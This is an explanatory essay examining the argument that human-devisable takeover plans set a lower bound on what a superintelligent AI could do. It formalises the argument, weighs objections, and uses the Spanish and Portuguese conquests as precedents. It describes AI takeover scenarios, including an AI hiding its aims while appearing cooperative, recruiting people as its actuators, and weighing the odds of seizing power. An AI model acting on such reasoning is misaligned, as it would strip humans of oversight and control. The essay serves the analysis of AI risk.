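# Human Plans as a Lower Bound on What a Superintelligence Could Do

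## What the lower-bound argument claims and where it came from

The lower-bound argument is about how dangerous very capable artificial intelligence could be. If people could devise a workable plan for seizing control of the world, an AI better than people at everything the plan requires could do at least as well, since it could fall back on the human plan. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known wording in 2022.

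The lower-bound argument grew out of a recurring dispute. Someone says that a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity, and a sceptic asks how a program in a data centre would manage that, given that people own the data centre, the power stations and the armies. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a chapter on this exchange in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its companion web page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the questions the chapter answers, such as how an AI could beat humanity in a fight or threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer. A believer can reply that nobody can foresee what a much cleverer opponent would do, which may be true but gives the sceptic nothing to examine. The alternative is to describe a plan that a person thought of and offer it as the least such a system could do.

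Some terms in this exchange are used more loosely elsewhere. Here, a human-level AI can do roughly any intellectual task about as well as a capable person, and a superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field, including strategy and social skill. The popular explainer site Wait But Why makes the same distinction in plainer language. Both of its definitions include the phrase "across the board", which excludes a program like Stockfish because it beats every living person at chess but can do nothing else.

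In a takeover, an AI or a group of AIs gains control of the world, and humans cannot reverse it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, divides the risk into two parts: the AI's aims conflict with humanity's (misalignment), and it is able to overpower us. The lower-bound argument concerns only the AI's ability to overpower us. A critic could accept the whole argument and still expect no takeover because they think developers will manage to build AIs with harmless aims.

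A lower bound is a value that the true quantity cannot fall below. If a forty-tonne lorry has crossed a bridge, we know the bridge can carry at least forty tonnes, even if we don't know its limit. The inference depends on the lorry having crossed. Nobody has carried out an imagined takeover plan, and most of the disagreement about the argument stems from this.

### Yudkowsky's 2022 statement

Yudkowsky's wording comes from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay he posted online in June 2022. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI at or above the human level, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), will kill everyone. He wrote it for readers who already accepted that a capable AI might pursue goals indifferent to human life. He introduced it as a poorly organised set of rants, which he published because several attempts at something better had failed.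 The lower-bound passage is part of one item. In it, he briefly answers objections he had heard many times, and he did not present it as a proof.

Two claims appear together near the top of the list. One is that AI can surpass human ability. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. He granted that limits exist, but thought they lay far above human ability. For example, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, however clever the reasoner. In a 2023 follow-up interview on the podcast Bankless, he made the same point with chimpanzees: humans beat them by inventing new technology, not by making cleverer use of grass and trees.

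The other claim is that a route a human can describe is already enough. Yudkowsky wrote that a system with enough cognitive power and a moderately good connection to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities" that no longer depend on human infrastructure. He then sketched one route, through molecular nanotechnology, and called it his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He ended the item with another lower bound, writing that losing such a conflict looks "at least as deadly as" everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

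A person can hold either of these claims without the other, though people often run them together. Someone might expect AI to far surpass humans in mathematics and engineering, yet doubt that any amount of thinking would let an AI in a data centre win a war. Another person might find the described route workable but doubt that AI will ever surpass people. For them, the danger would come from anyone able to follow the route, including human groups. The lower bound depends on the route being sufficient and on the AI being able to carry it out as well as people could. If human ability is not a ceiling for AI, what an AI could do probably exceeds that bound, perhaps by a lot.

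Objections therefore differ in whether they challenge the lower bound itself or only how far a superintelligence could exceed it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites two critics, Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who argue that the complexity of the environment limits how far ahead any mind can predict. Lawrence gives the example of time-series forecasting, where uncertainty grows quickly as the forecast extends further ahead. If they are right, an AI might be vastly better than people at physics but only somewhat better at foreseeing the course of a conflict. That would narrow the gap between the lower bound and what the AI could actually do, but the bound would still hold, provided the human plan needs no more foresight than humans have.

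In a reply, the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI could kill everyone without taking over, because both sides can lose a conflict. If an AI killed everyone in a society like the present one, it would probably doom itself too, since people run the power grids and chip factories on which it depends. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, because his claim was about capabilities *independent* of human infrastructure. But the objection does add a step to the plan, which has to end with the AI able to keep its own machines running. That step is much harder to describe convincingly than the attack.

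### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The online resources to Yudkowsky and Soares's book use chess to explain how someone can be confident about the result of a contest without knowing how it will go, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. A person playing Stockfish 17 cannot predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win.

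Elo ratings quantify this in chess. The weaker player's expected score per game is calculated from the ratings alone, without considering any moves, as 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the gap between the two ratings. A casual player might be rated 1,100, and a recent version of Stockfish is rated about 3,550. With that gap of 2,450, the casual player's expected score is about one point per 1.3 million games.

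Yudkowsky and Soares explain why someone can be more confident about the result of a chess game than about any of the moves, even though the moves strictly determine the result. The rules are fully known, but no player can see all their consequences, and a stronger player sees more of them. When Stockfish makes a move that looks pointless, the sensible conclusion is that the human has missed something in the position. Similarly, a person who can see no way for humanity to lose to AI has learned mainly about the limits of their own view.

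Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, explicitly extends the point from chess to the world. "The world is a larger chess board," he says, and machines may one day make better moves on it than humans. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the passage.

A sceptic has good reason to stay unsatisfied, because the chess forecast is based on an enormous record of games between people and machines, and there is no such record of contests for control of the world. The forecast also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king and three pawns against a full set, an ordinary player would win and could predict the win beforehand. We can therefore use the comparison to predict a winner only if we know what each side starts with, and an AI confined to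 rented computers starts with very little. MIRI argues that the real world is less forgiving to the weaker side than chess is, because it allows many more kinds of attack. MIRI may be right, but the real world also allows the weaker side some defences that chess doesn't, such as cutting the power to the AI's computers.

The comparison with Stockfish doesn't show that a winning line exists from the position the AI would actually be in. We know that winning lines exist against a casual player from the opening position because Stockfish finds them every time. A concrete plan is an attempt to show one for the real world, so sceptics reasonably keep asking for a plan after hearing the comparison.

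### Why a supplied plan should fall short of the real danger

People who answer the request usually warn that a superintelligence would come up with a better plan than theirs. The forum post *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes a speaker who compares the situation to asking a dog how its owner might kill it. The dog could think of little besides biting. People asked how an AI might kill them name viruses because they already know about them.

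The comparison has a problem that the speaker does not mention. Humans are worse at biting than dogs, so the dog's suggestion would be a poor lower bound on what its owner could do, even though the owner is far more dangerous than the dog imagines. A plan is a lower bound only if the stronger party can match the weaker one at the particular things the plan calls for, and being more capable overall does not guarantee that.

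Yudkowsky and Soares also had practical reasons for telling a milder story than the one they feared. In a long scenario in their book, a fictional company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable that destroys humanity. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and jumped from there to superintelligence. They thought readers would find that leap less believable, even though history contains such leaps. Their example is the morning in August 1945 when the world learned of the atomic bomb.

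*Why did you pick this setup?* goes further and calls the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". It predicts that the true future will be full of details that would look absurd in fiction, much as an account of social media would have baffled most people in 1925. It also points out that every added detail is another chance for the story to be wrong. A story that depends on ten independent choices, each 80% likely to match what happens, has about an 11% chance of coming true. *Resources for Part II* therefore says that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that the outcome can be easier to foresee than the path when many paths lead to the same place.

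That defence is sound as far as it goes, because a low chance that events will follow a story exactly is no evidence that the plan in the story would fail if an AI tried it. But it relies on a different argument, that many paths converge, which requires a survey of paths rather than the one workable plan that the lower-bound argument needs. Yudkowsky and Soares say they lacked the room to write ten stories, let alone a hundred. They also say their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story, and they invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well.

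Not everything in the Sable story is a deliberate understatement. According to the book's index of questions about the scenario, the story ends as it does because that is Yudkowsky and Soares's "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. Unlike a sound lower bound, a best guess can be too high as well as too low. A critic who finds the ending far-fetched has therefore not yet argued against the slower steps that come before it.

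A stronger position holds that no human criticism of a plan could ever count. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom* (2018), the philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasises that a superintelligence would not plan so stupidly that humans could detect real weaknesses in its scheme. This is a fair enough remark about superintelligence, but it doesn't answer someone who has found a hole in a proposed plan. A person came up with that plan, and if it fails, it doesn't set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The believer may still be right that a better plan exists, but then has to rely on the chess comparison again.

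### From Bostrom's scenario to the present

The reasoning behind the lower-bound argument predates its name and appears in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press). He imagined a fast-thinking AI gaining physical power within about a week. He acknowledged that he was "not that smart" and that a mind running a million times faster than his, with more than nineteen thousand years of thinking time in that week, might well find a better way.

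Bostrom gave the takeover scenario its most systematic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* describes the scenario's four phases: researchers build an AI that can help to improve itself, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, it prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and finally it acts in the open. Bostrom also listed six "superpowers" that would matter for taking control, including strategy, social manipulation and technology research. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that met this standard in strategy would be likely to win almost by definition, but a sceptic can still doubt that any AI will ever meet it.

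The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different doubt in a review that the same summary quotes. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. This is a serious objection to inferring how much power an AI would have from how intelligent it is. It has much less force against the lower-bound argument, which needs no general law connecting the two and depends only on whether an AI could carry out a particular plan. Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the argument is easier to defend than Bostrom's in that respect, though it depends entirely on the plan chosen.

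Later versions of the argument define the lower bound differently. In *The Problem*, MIRI sets its "minimum floor on capabilities" by asking the reader to picture a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. This bound is also based on human abilities, but it describes a workforce rather than a plan, and the reader has to infer what such a nation could conquer from what it could invent.

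The Sable scenario followed in September 2025, and other people have since adapted it. The video channel AI in Context, run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold it in 40 minutes, and its makers published a list of changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the changes shorten the plot. Others bring Sable closer to existing systems by removing abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares had given it but that the models of the day lacked, such as reasoning in raw numerical vectors. This leaves fewer abilities for a sceptic to dispute. The companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources on how realistic the story is and on harmful uses of AI agents that have already occurred, including a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported.

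## Writing the argument out so that each premise can be checked

Three premises and one inequality are enough to state the lower-bound argument. Let *p*(plan, agent) be the chance that an agent succeeds with a plan against a given set of opponents, and let *R* be the reference plan, *H* the humans and *A* the AI.

1. Availability: *R* is one of the plans the AI could attempt.
2. Matching: the AI would carry out *R* at least as well as the humans would, so *p*(*R*, *A*) ≥ *p*(*R*, *H*).
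3. Selection: the AI attempts whichever available plan has the best chance of success. Call that plan *B*.

Since *R* is available and *B* is the best plan available, *B* gives the AI at least as good a chance as *R* does. Matching supplies the rest:

*p*(*B*, *A*) ≥ *p*(*R*, *A*) ≥ *p*(*R*, *H*)

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. If the conclusion seems unimpressive, it must be because the number on the right seems small.

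Both sides of the inequality must use the same opponents and the same standard of success. The comparison changes if the opponents would adapt to an AI differently than to people, or if the standard of success is looser. For example, a colonel who seizes one capital has not taken over the world, so his success is a lower bound only on what an AI could do to one capital. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks under what conditions AI systems gaining power would mean that humans lose theirs. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

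The inequality resembles a condition defined in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. An agent is "instrumentally efficient" relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. The lower-bound argument needs a much weaker condition. An AI could overlook hundreds of good human ideas, and so not be efficient, but still do as well as the one plan *R*. This difference matters because, according to the entry, the only known efficient agents, such as perfect players of noughts and crosses, operate in very limited domains.

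### Whether the plan is open to a machine

Availability is easy to overlook because an AI can read the words people use to describe plans. But a general can order troops into a capital only because they recognise his rank, and a program has no rank. It also cannot hold office, sign a contract in its own name or carry a box across a room.

The usual reply is that people would do these things for the AI. Bensinger points out in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that humans who do physical work for an AI are its actuators, the parts of a machine that move things. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini add in *Artificial Intelligence* that people may hand over power voluntarily, for example if armies let AI control their drones. Both replies are plausible, but they add a step to the plan that can fail. If the humans' plan was to order the troops in, the AI has to get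 someone to give that order. A fair comparison is between the humans' original plan and the AI's adapted version, with every extra step counted.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), divide intelligence into capability and power. A general's rank is a form of power, and an AI does not acquire it just by being a better strategist than the general.

The same difficulty appears in the reverse of the lower-bound argument, where humans copy an AI. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them similar influence. Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. An AI copying a human plan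 has less trouble of that kind, since people can understand the plan and have often written it down. But a new AI may not be "similarly sized", because it may start with far fewer resources than the people whose plan it copies.

### Five steps, and one weak one

Suppose that *R* has five steps, that all of them must succeed, and that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. The plan's chance of success is then the product of the steps' chances.

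| Who attempts the plan | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.6 at all five | 0.078 |
| AI that is better throughout | 0.9 at all five | 0.59 |
| AI with one severe weakness | 0.9 at four, 0.1 at one | 0.066 |
| AI with two moderate weaknesses | 0.9 at three, 0.3 at two | 0.066 |

The AI with one severe weakness averages 0.74 per step, compared with 0.6 for the humans, but still does worse than they do. One missing skill can therefore make the bound fail, so a high average across many tests is poor evidence for the matching premise.

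An AI can do worse than the humans at one step and still match them on the plan as a whole. With a 0.9 chance of success at each of the other four steps, it needs only about 0.12 at the fifth to match them. But anyone who relies on this has to estimate the size of each advantage and shortfall. Those estimates are unnecessary if the AI is at least as good at every step, so the premise is best checked one step at a time.

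The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much lacking a body would hurt the AI's chances. Suppose the AI that is better throughout needs a sixth step, finding people to do its physical work, and has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at it. Its overall chance drops from 0.59 to 0.47. The extra step would cancel its whole advantage only if its chance of success at that step were below about 0.13. So in this example, lacking a body reduces the AI's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. This conclusion doesn't carry over to a plan with physical work at every stage.

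Real steps are rarely independent. If the plotters lose secrecy, for instance, several steps may fail together. In the extreme case, a single underlying event decides all five steps, so the humans succeed with probability 0.6 and the better AI with probability 0.9. That makes the AI 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the humans, compared with nearly eight times when the steps are independent. Dependence can't raise the chance of success above 0.1 for the AI with the severe weakness, because a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step.

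### Choosing the right plan

Being able to carry out *R* doesn't help an AI if it attempts a worse plan that looks better. It has to choose by its own estimates of each plan's chance of success, which may be wrong. Suppose each estimate is within 0.05 of the truth. The AI might underrate *R* by 0.05 and overrate a rival plan by 0.05, so the plan it chooses could have a chance as much as 0.1 lower than *R*'s. An AI that would have had a 0.59 chance with *R* still has at least 0.49. An AI that only equals the humans' 0.078 has no guaranteed chance of success, because the possible loss of 0.1 is larger than 0.078.

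Considering more plans does not necessarily help. The more plans an AI compares, the greater the risk that it ranks one first because it overestimated that plan. A chess program corrects such errors over millions of practice games, but an AI cannot practise a takeover against the real world.

Greater overall capability doesn't guarantee good choices between plans either. Arbital gives the example of corporations, whose share prices often jump when they dismiss a chief executive or abandon a policy that many outsiders had recognised as a mistake for years. A large company can do things that none of those outsiders could do alone, yet it passes over better plans that they can see.

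Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show how much depends on selection. Imagine playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, and assigning a probability to each move it might make. Now imagine playing RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your predictions would be the same for both programs. But an unlikely move from Deep Blue would make you expect to lose sooner, because it has probably found something you missed, while one from RandomBlue would make you expect to win sooner. If an AI rejected *R* for a stranger plan, whether that was bad news for humanity would depend on which program the AI resembled.

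Someone could drop the selection premise and claim only that at least one of the plans open to the AI would let it do as well as the humans. This weaker claim is true, but it doesn't show that the AI would select such a plan, just as being able to dial every combination on a safe doesn't mean that someone knows which one opens it.

### What an AI could do and what it would do

The selection premise describes an AI that is trying to take over, so the inequality gives its chance of success if it tried and no reason to think it would try. Bensinger's numbered argument has a separate premise for each claim. One is that AIs capable of scientific reasoning will by default want to kill everyone if they can, unless they value human survival. The other is that they will be able to if they want. The lower-bound argument supports only the second premise.

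The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed the missing half in detail. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do instead. The choice depends on five factors: how content the AI would be with the alternative, how much it values the world after a takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it thinks it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing. Of these, the lower bound bears only on the AI's chance of success.

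In a later essay, Carlsmith describes an employee considering whether to hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under another name. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she values keeping her job at 0, a successful theft at 4 (after subtracting her dislike of stealing and of life on the run), and failure at −40. If her chance of success is *p*, the theft is worth 4*p* − 40(1 − *p*) to her, which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.91.

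An AI with the same preferences would also refrain if its chance of success were 0.59, although that is more than seven times the humans' chance in the five-step example. If it lost only 1 point by failing, the threshold would fall to 0.2 and it would go ahead.

As Carlsmith observes, the classic arguments for AI risk avoid most of this calculation by assuming an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. When success is almost certain, the AI need not worry about failing. When there are many routes, it can probably find one that involves nothing it objects to doing. It then needs only a slight preference for having taken over to make an attempt. A reference plan establishes neither condition, because it describes a single route whose chance of success may be modest. Showing that an AI could take over with a chance of 0.1 is alarming, but it does not show that the AI would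 try.

The line between ability and incentive is slightly blurred. Carlsmith's framework also requires that the AI consider takeover plans and stick to the plan it chooses. These requirements overlap with the premises of the inequality, because an AI can't select a plan that never occurs to it, and one that tends to abandon plans halfway may not match people who finish theirs.

Doubts about incentives otherwise don't change the bound. AI Impacts argues, for example, that the kind of goal-directedness that economic pressure favours may not imply "a zealous drive to control the universe". An AI might then be able to take over but never try. Its ability would still matter, because someone else could have the motive. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) assumes that an AI can dominate humanity, and points out that if it is obedient, the people who control it could use it to take over.

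### Where the number on the right comes from

If humans would have a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding with *R*, the inequality holds, but the bound is too low to worry about. Uncertainty about that chance also weakens the bound. If reasonable estimates range from 0.001 to 0.3, the bound is 0.001, and if they go down to zero, there is no useful bound. The argument is therefore only as good as the evidence that the reference plan would work. People have used four kinds of evidence, which vary greatly in strength.

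The argument starts with things people have actually done. A past seizure of power shows that it was possible, but not how likely it was, because chroniclers remember the winners better than the many who tried the same thing and failed.

Arguments from numbers start with what human workers are known to produce and extrapolate to what a very large workforce of AIs could do. Bales and colleagues, citing Holden Karnofsky, call this advantage in numbers "supernumerosity". Software is easy to copy, so the population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if they cooperated, they might be numerous enough to seize power. We can check one worker's output against existing records, but we have to infer whether the copies would cooperate and whether their combined output would give them control.

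Engineering calculations are a third source. In exploratory engineering, people use known physics to work out what a technology could do before anyone can build it. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he wrote of "physically attainable lower bounds" on nanotechnology. Such a calculation can be quite reliable about the finished device, but it doesn't establish whether an AI could get the device built.

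Imagined plans are the weakest evidence. They can cover every step because a writer is free to fill any gap, but nobody has tried the steps, and their chances of success are guesses. Yudkowsky's 2022 route combined calculations about what the technology could do with an imagined account of how an AI would obtain it, so any estimate of whether the whole route would work is no more reliable than the guess about the imagined part.

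Plans with stronger historical evidence behind them tend to fit an AI worse. Conquerors had bodies, followers and often a legal claim to office, so the availability premise is hard to satisfy for their plans. A plan invented for an AI can avoid relying on these things, but no humans have ever been in the position it describes, so *H* has to be an imaginary team of people who can act only through computers.

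### Whether the argument is true by definition

A critic may object that the argument shows only how the word "superintelligence" is used. If the word means an AI that is better than people at practically everything, including strategy, then such an AI could match a human plan by definition.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue this way in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In response to the suggestion that humans could stop a superintelligence by withholding resources or switching it off, they cite Bostrom's definition, which puts a superintelligence far ahead of people in "virtually all domains of interest", and infer that it would probably find ways to acquire resources without our help. They add examples, such as profitable trading on financial markets, but rely mainly on the definition. Their inference comes close to a fault they criticise in a different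 argument, which its defenders can rescue only by making it trivially true and "completely uninformative".

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, describes a drawback of this way of arguing. It distinguishes three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. The post rates an AI as likely to have all six of Bostrom's superpowers only under the first meaning. But under that meaning it also rates a rapid rise to superintelligence as highly unlikely, because the AI would have no single quantity to increase. These ratings are subjective, and a commenter fairly replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. Still, anyone who makes the matching premise true by definition has to argue separately that somebody will build a system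 that meets the definition.

The definition also settles less than the charge implies. An AI can have superior cognitive performance without having money, an army or hands, so availability remains an open question. The humans' chance of succeeding with *R* doesn't depend on how superintelligence is defined. Even matching does not quite follow from Bostrom's wording, because "virtually all" domains allows for exceptions, and in the five-step example a single exception put the AI below the humans.

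The best remedy is to drop the word and list the tasks that *R* calls for. Bales and colleagues take this approach when they say that the case for AI gaining power needs no unified notion of intelligence, only systems that are highly capable at the tasks useful for gaining power. They suggest the name "supercapability". A particular AI could fail at a task on the list, so the premise is no longer true by definition. The AI need not beat people at every task, because it only has to match them at tasks they already do as well as anyone could. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* allows for such tasks with the phrase "strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal".

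With the premise in this form, the argument can also apply to systems that nobody would call superintelligent. A commenter on Arbital's entry on efficiency writes that being smarter than humans in every way is sufficient for many interesting phenomena "but not a necessary condition for almost anything". An AI that wrote bad poetry and could not follow a football match might still do every task on the list as well as people do.

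## Basing the bound on conquests and coups that happened

A successful takeover is an existence proof, meaning that it shows something is possible because it has happened. It proves that all of its steps were possible together, including those a planner would not have thought to list. Hernán Cortés must have completed every step that the conquest of Mexico required, whereas someone who invents a plan can overlook the step that would have ruined it. If people achieved a takeover, their chance of success was therefore certainly above zero.

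However, nobody has ever taken over the whole world. The Mongol Empire at its height ruled perhaps a quarter of the people then alive, as did the British Empire centuries later, and both broke up. The inequality also holds only if the AI and the humans face the same opponents, so the conquest of Mexico sets a bound only on what an AI in Cortés's position could have done to Mexico in 1519. To get a bound for the present world, one has to argue that the case generalises. History is more useful for the modest purpose of refuting the claim that a small or weak party can never take over a much larger one.

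### Three conquests by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wanted to refute a rule he had heard from several people, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarised it, an entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined, so it must either start as something like the United States or China or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. If the rule is right, an AI that escapes from one company's computers is not much of a threat unless it can first outgrow the world economy.

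In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) replied with three cases from the early sixteenth century. Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan, the island capital of more than 200,000 people, and governed through him. The Spanish governor then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest Cortés for his illegal expedition. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. By July 1520 the city had risen against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and defeated 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

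Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached Inca territory in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war. He said he came in peace, captured the emperor at their first meeting, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some of the Inca generals then helped him take the capital, Cuzco. One of the Spaniards' puppet rulers, Manco Inca, later escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. The Spaniards did not have full control until 1572.

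The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, helped the Portuguese king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand soldiers and got more help from home than the other two. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed the plan by 1513, which is generous because he failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515. He wanted ports rather than whole empires, but he succeeded without the help of a plague or a civil war, which makes his case important in the dispute that followed.

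Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about its target and is divided by infighting. Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic cunning have to be better than its opponents', but "not that much better". An AI might therefore need no new physical technology, only better software for tasks such as propaganda, military intelligence and piloting drones. He suggested imagining a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

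The three conquests refute only part of the rule he opposed. They count against the claim that a conqueror must *start* with more power than its opponents, but not against the claim that it must have more by the end. Cortés began with far less power than the Aztecs, but the army he led in May 1521 was about as large as theirs, so a defender of the rule could say that he won because he had by then assembled enough power to win. For someone worried about AI, the cases still show that a small starting position does not guarantee safety. But how a newcomer gathers power also matters, and Cortés did so mostly because local people in Mexico joined him.

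### Did disease do the work?

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war, and some estimates put the eventual death toll at 60% to 90% of the population. In Mexico it struck between Cortés's flight from the capital and his return. If smallpox destroyed these empires, we can learn little from their fall about what modest advantages in weapons and cunning can achieve.

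Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that if a small force could beat an opponent 10,000 times its size, and disease had made that opponent 90% weaker, then the force could still beat a healthy opponent 1,000 times its size. Barnett did not accept that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength. With its chain of command broken and its survivors sick, it might keep almost none. Most of their disagreement was about this point, which Kokotajlo's arithmetic can't settle.

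Kokotajlo at first made a partial concession, adding the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. After reading what he called three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct.

One of those books was a nineteenth-century history of both American conquests. Before finishing it, he published his expectations, with a confidence level for each, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox. He did conclude this, and thought the chance might even exceed 50%, mainly because Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. The revolt that drove Cortés out began after his men massacred nobles at a festival while he was away, so it might never have happened.

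Kokotajlo published his predictions in advance, which was good practice, but he also judged the results himself, and a reader pointed out that his criteria were vague. Another reader said that a book from the 1830s was a poor guide and recommended newer histories, such as Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. The timing shows that a few hundred men could seize control of the capital without help from smallpox, but not that they could have made their control irreversible, since they lost the capital within months and retook it only after the epidemic.

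Even if Kokotajlo should have kept his caveat, an AI whose plan depends on disorder could wait for some, and he pointed out that civil wars are common. But waiting is then a step in the plan, so any estimate of the plan's chance of success must also be multiplied by the chance that a suitable crisis arrives in time.

### Weapons, allies and luck

Other readers thought the technological gap in the Americas was much larger than Kokotajlo allowed. One cited a military historian who put Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of comparable Old World societies. Another stressed horses, because European infantry had needed centuries to learn to stop a cavalry charge and the Incas didn't have that long. Kokotajlo's reading partly supported this. In *predictions questions about conquistadors* he ranked horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armour, and said that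 the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory.

Kokotajlo based his case for cunning partly on a thought experiment in which Cortés gave his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them thoroughly and went home. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, even with their better local knowledge, and inferred that the Spaniards had some other advantage. This is an intuition about an event that never happened, and his later reading only partly supported it. He had expected, with 65% confidence, to find that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, but judged the result unclear. He was also surprised by how good the Aztecs' intelligence about Cortés had been from the start.

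There is better evidence that the conquistadors had an advantage in experience. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico and walked unarmed into a trap much like the one that had caught the Aztec emperor. An AI would have no comparable experience of taking over a world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, which is possible, but the conquests are no evidence for it. The gap in information would also be smaller, because people, like the AI, can read about Cortés.

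One objection is that the Spaniards' local allies did much of the conquering. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up between one in 80 and one in 200 of the attackers. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo's predictions argued that Cortés and Pizarro had brought down fairly new and very unpopular empires by joining the people who hated them. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture. Kokotajlo answered that the outcome still counts as conquest. He was concerned with the point after which the losers had no realistic chance of removing the invaders, even if full control took much longer.

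Kokotajlo is right about the outcome, but the critic's point changes the reference plan. For Cortés it was something like "find the enemies of the ruling power, lead them to victory, and dominate them afterwards". Robert Clive did much the same in Bengal in 1757, when he won the Battle of Plassey for the East India Company after the enemy's commander-in-chief agreed to change sides. An AI that tried to copy these men would need allies who had reason to join it and didn't foresee that it would dominate them afterwards. It would also need people to take it seriously enough to talk to it. Kokotajlo grants that claiming to speak for a powerful king may have been crucial in getting the conquistadors their first audiences.

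The three conquerors may also have been lucky, or Kokotajlo may have picked the cases that suited him. Cortés nearly lost everything in 1520. Kokotajlo replied that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also said they were not the few successes among many failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean in which to fail. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, and then found it.

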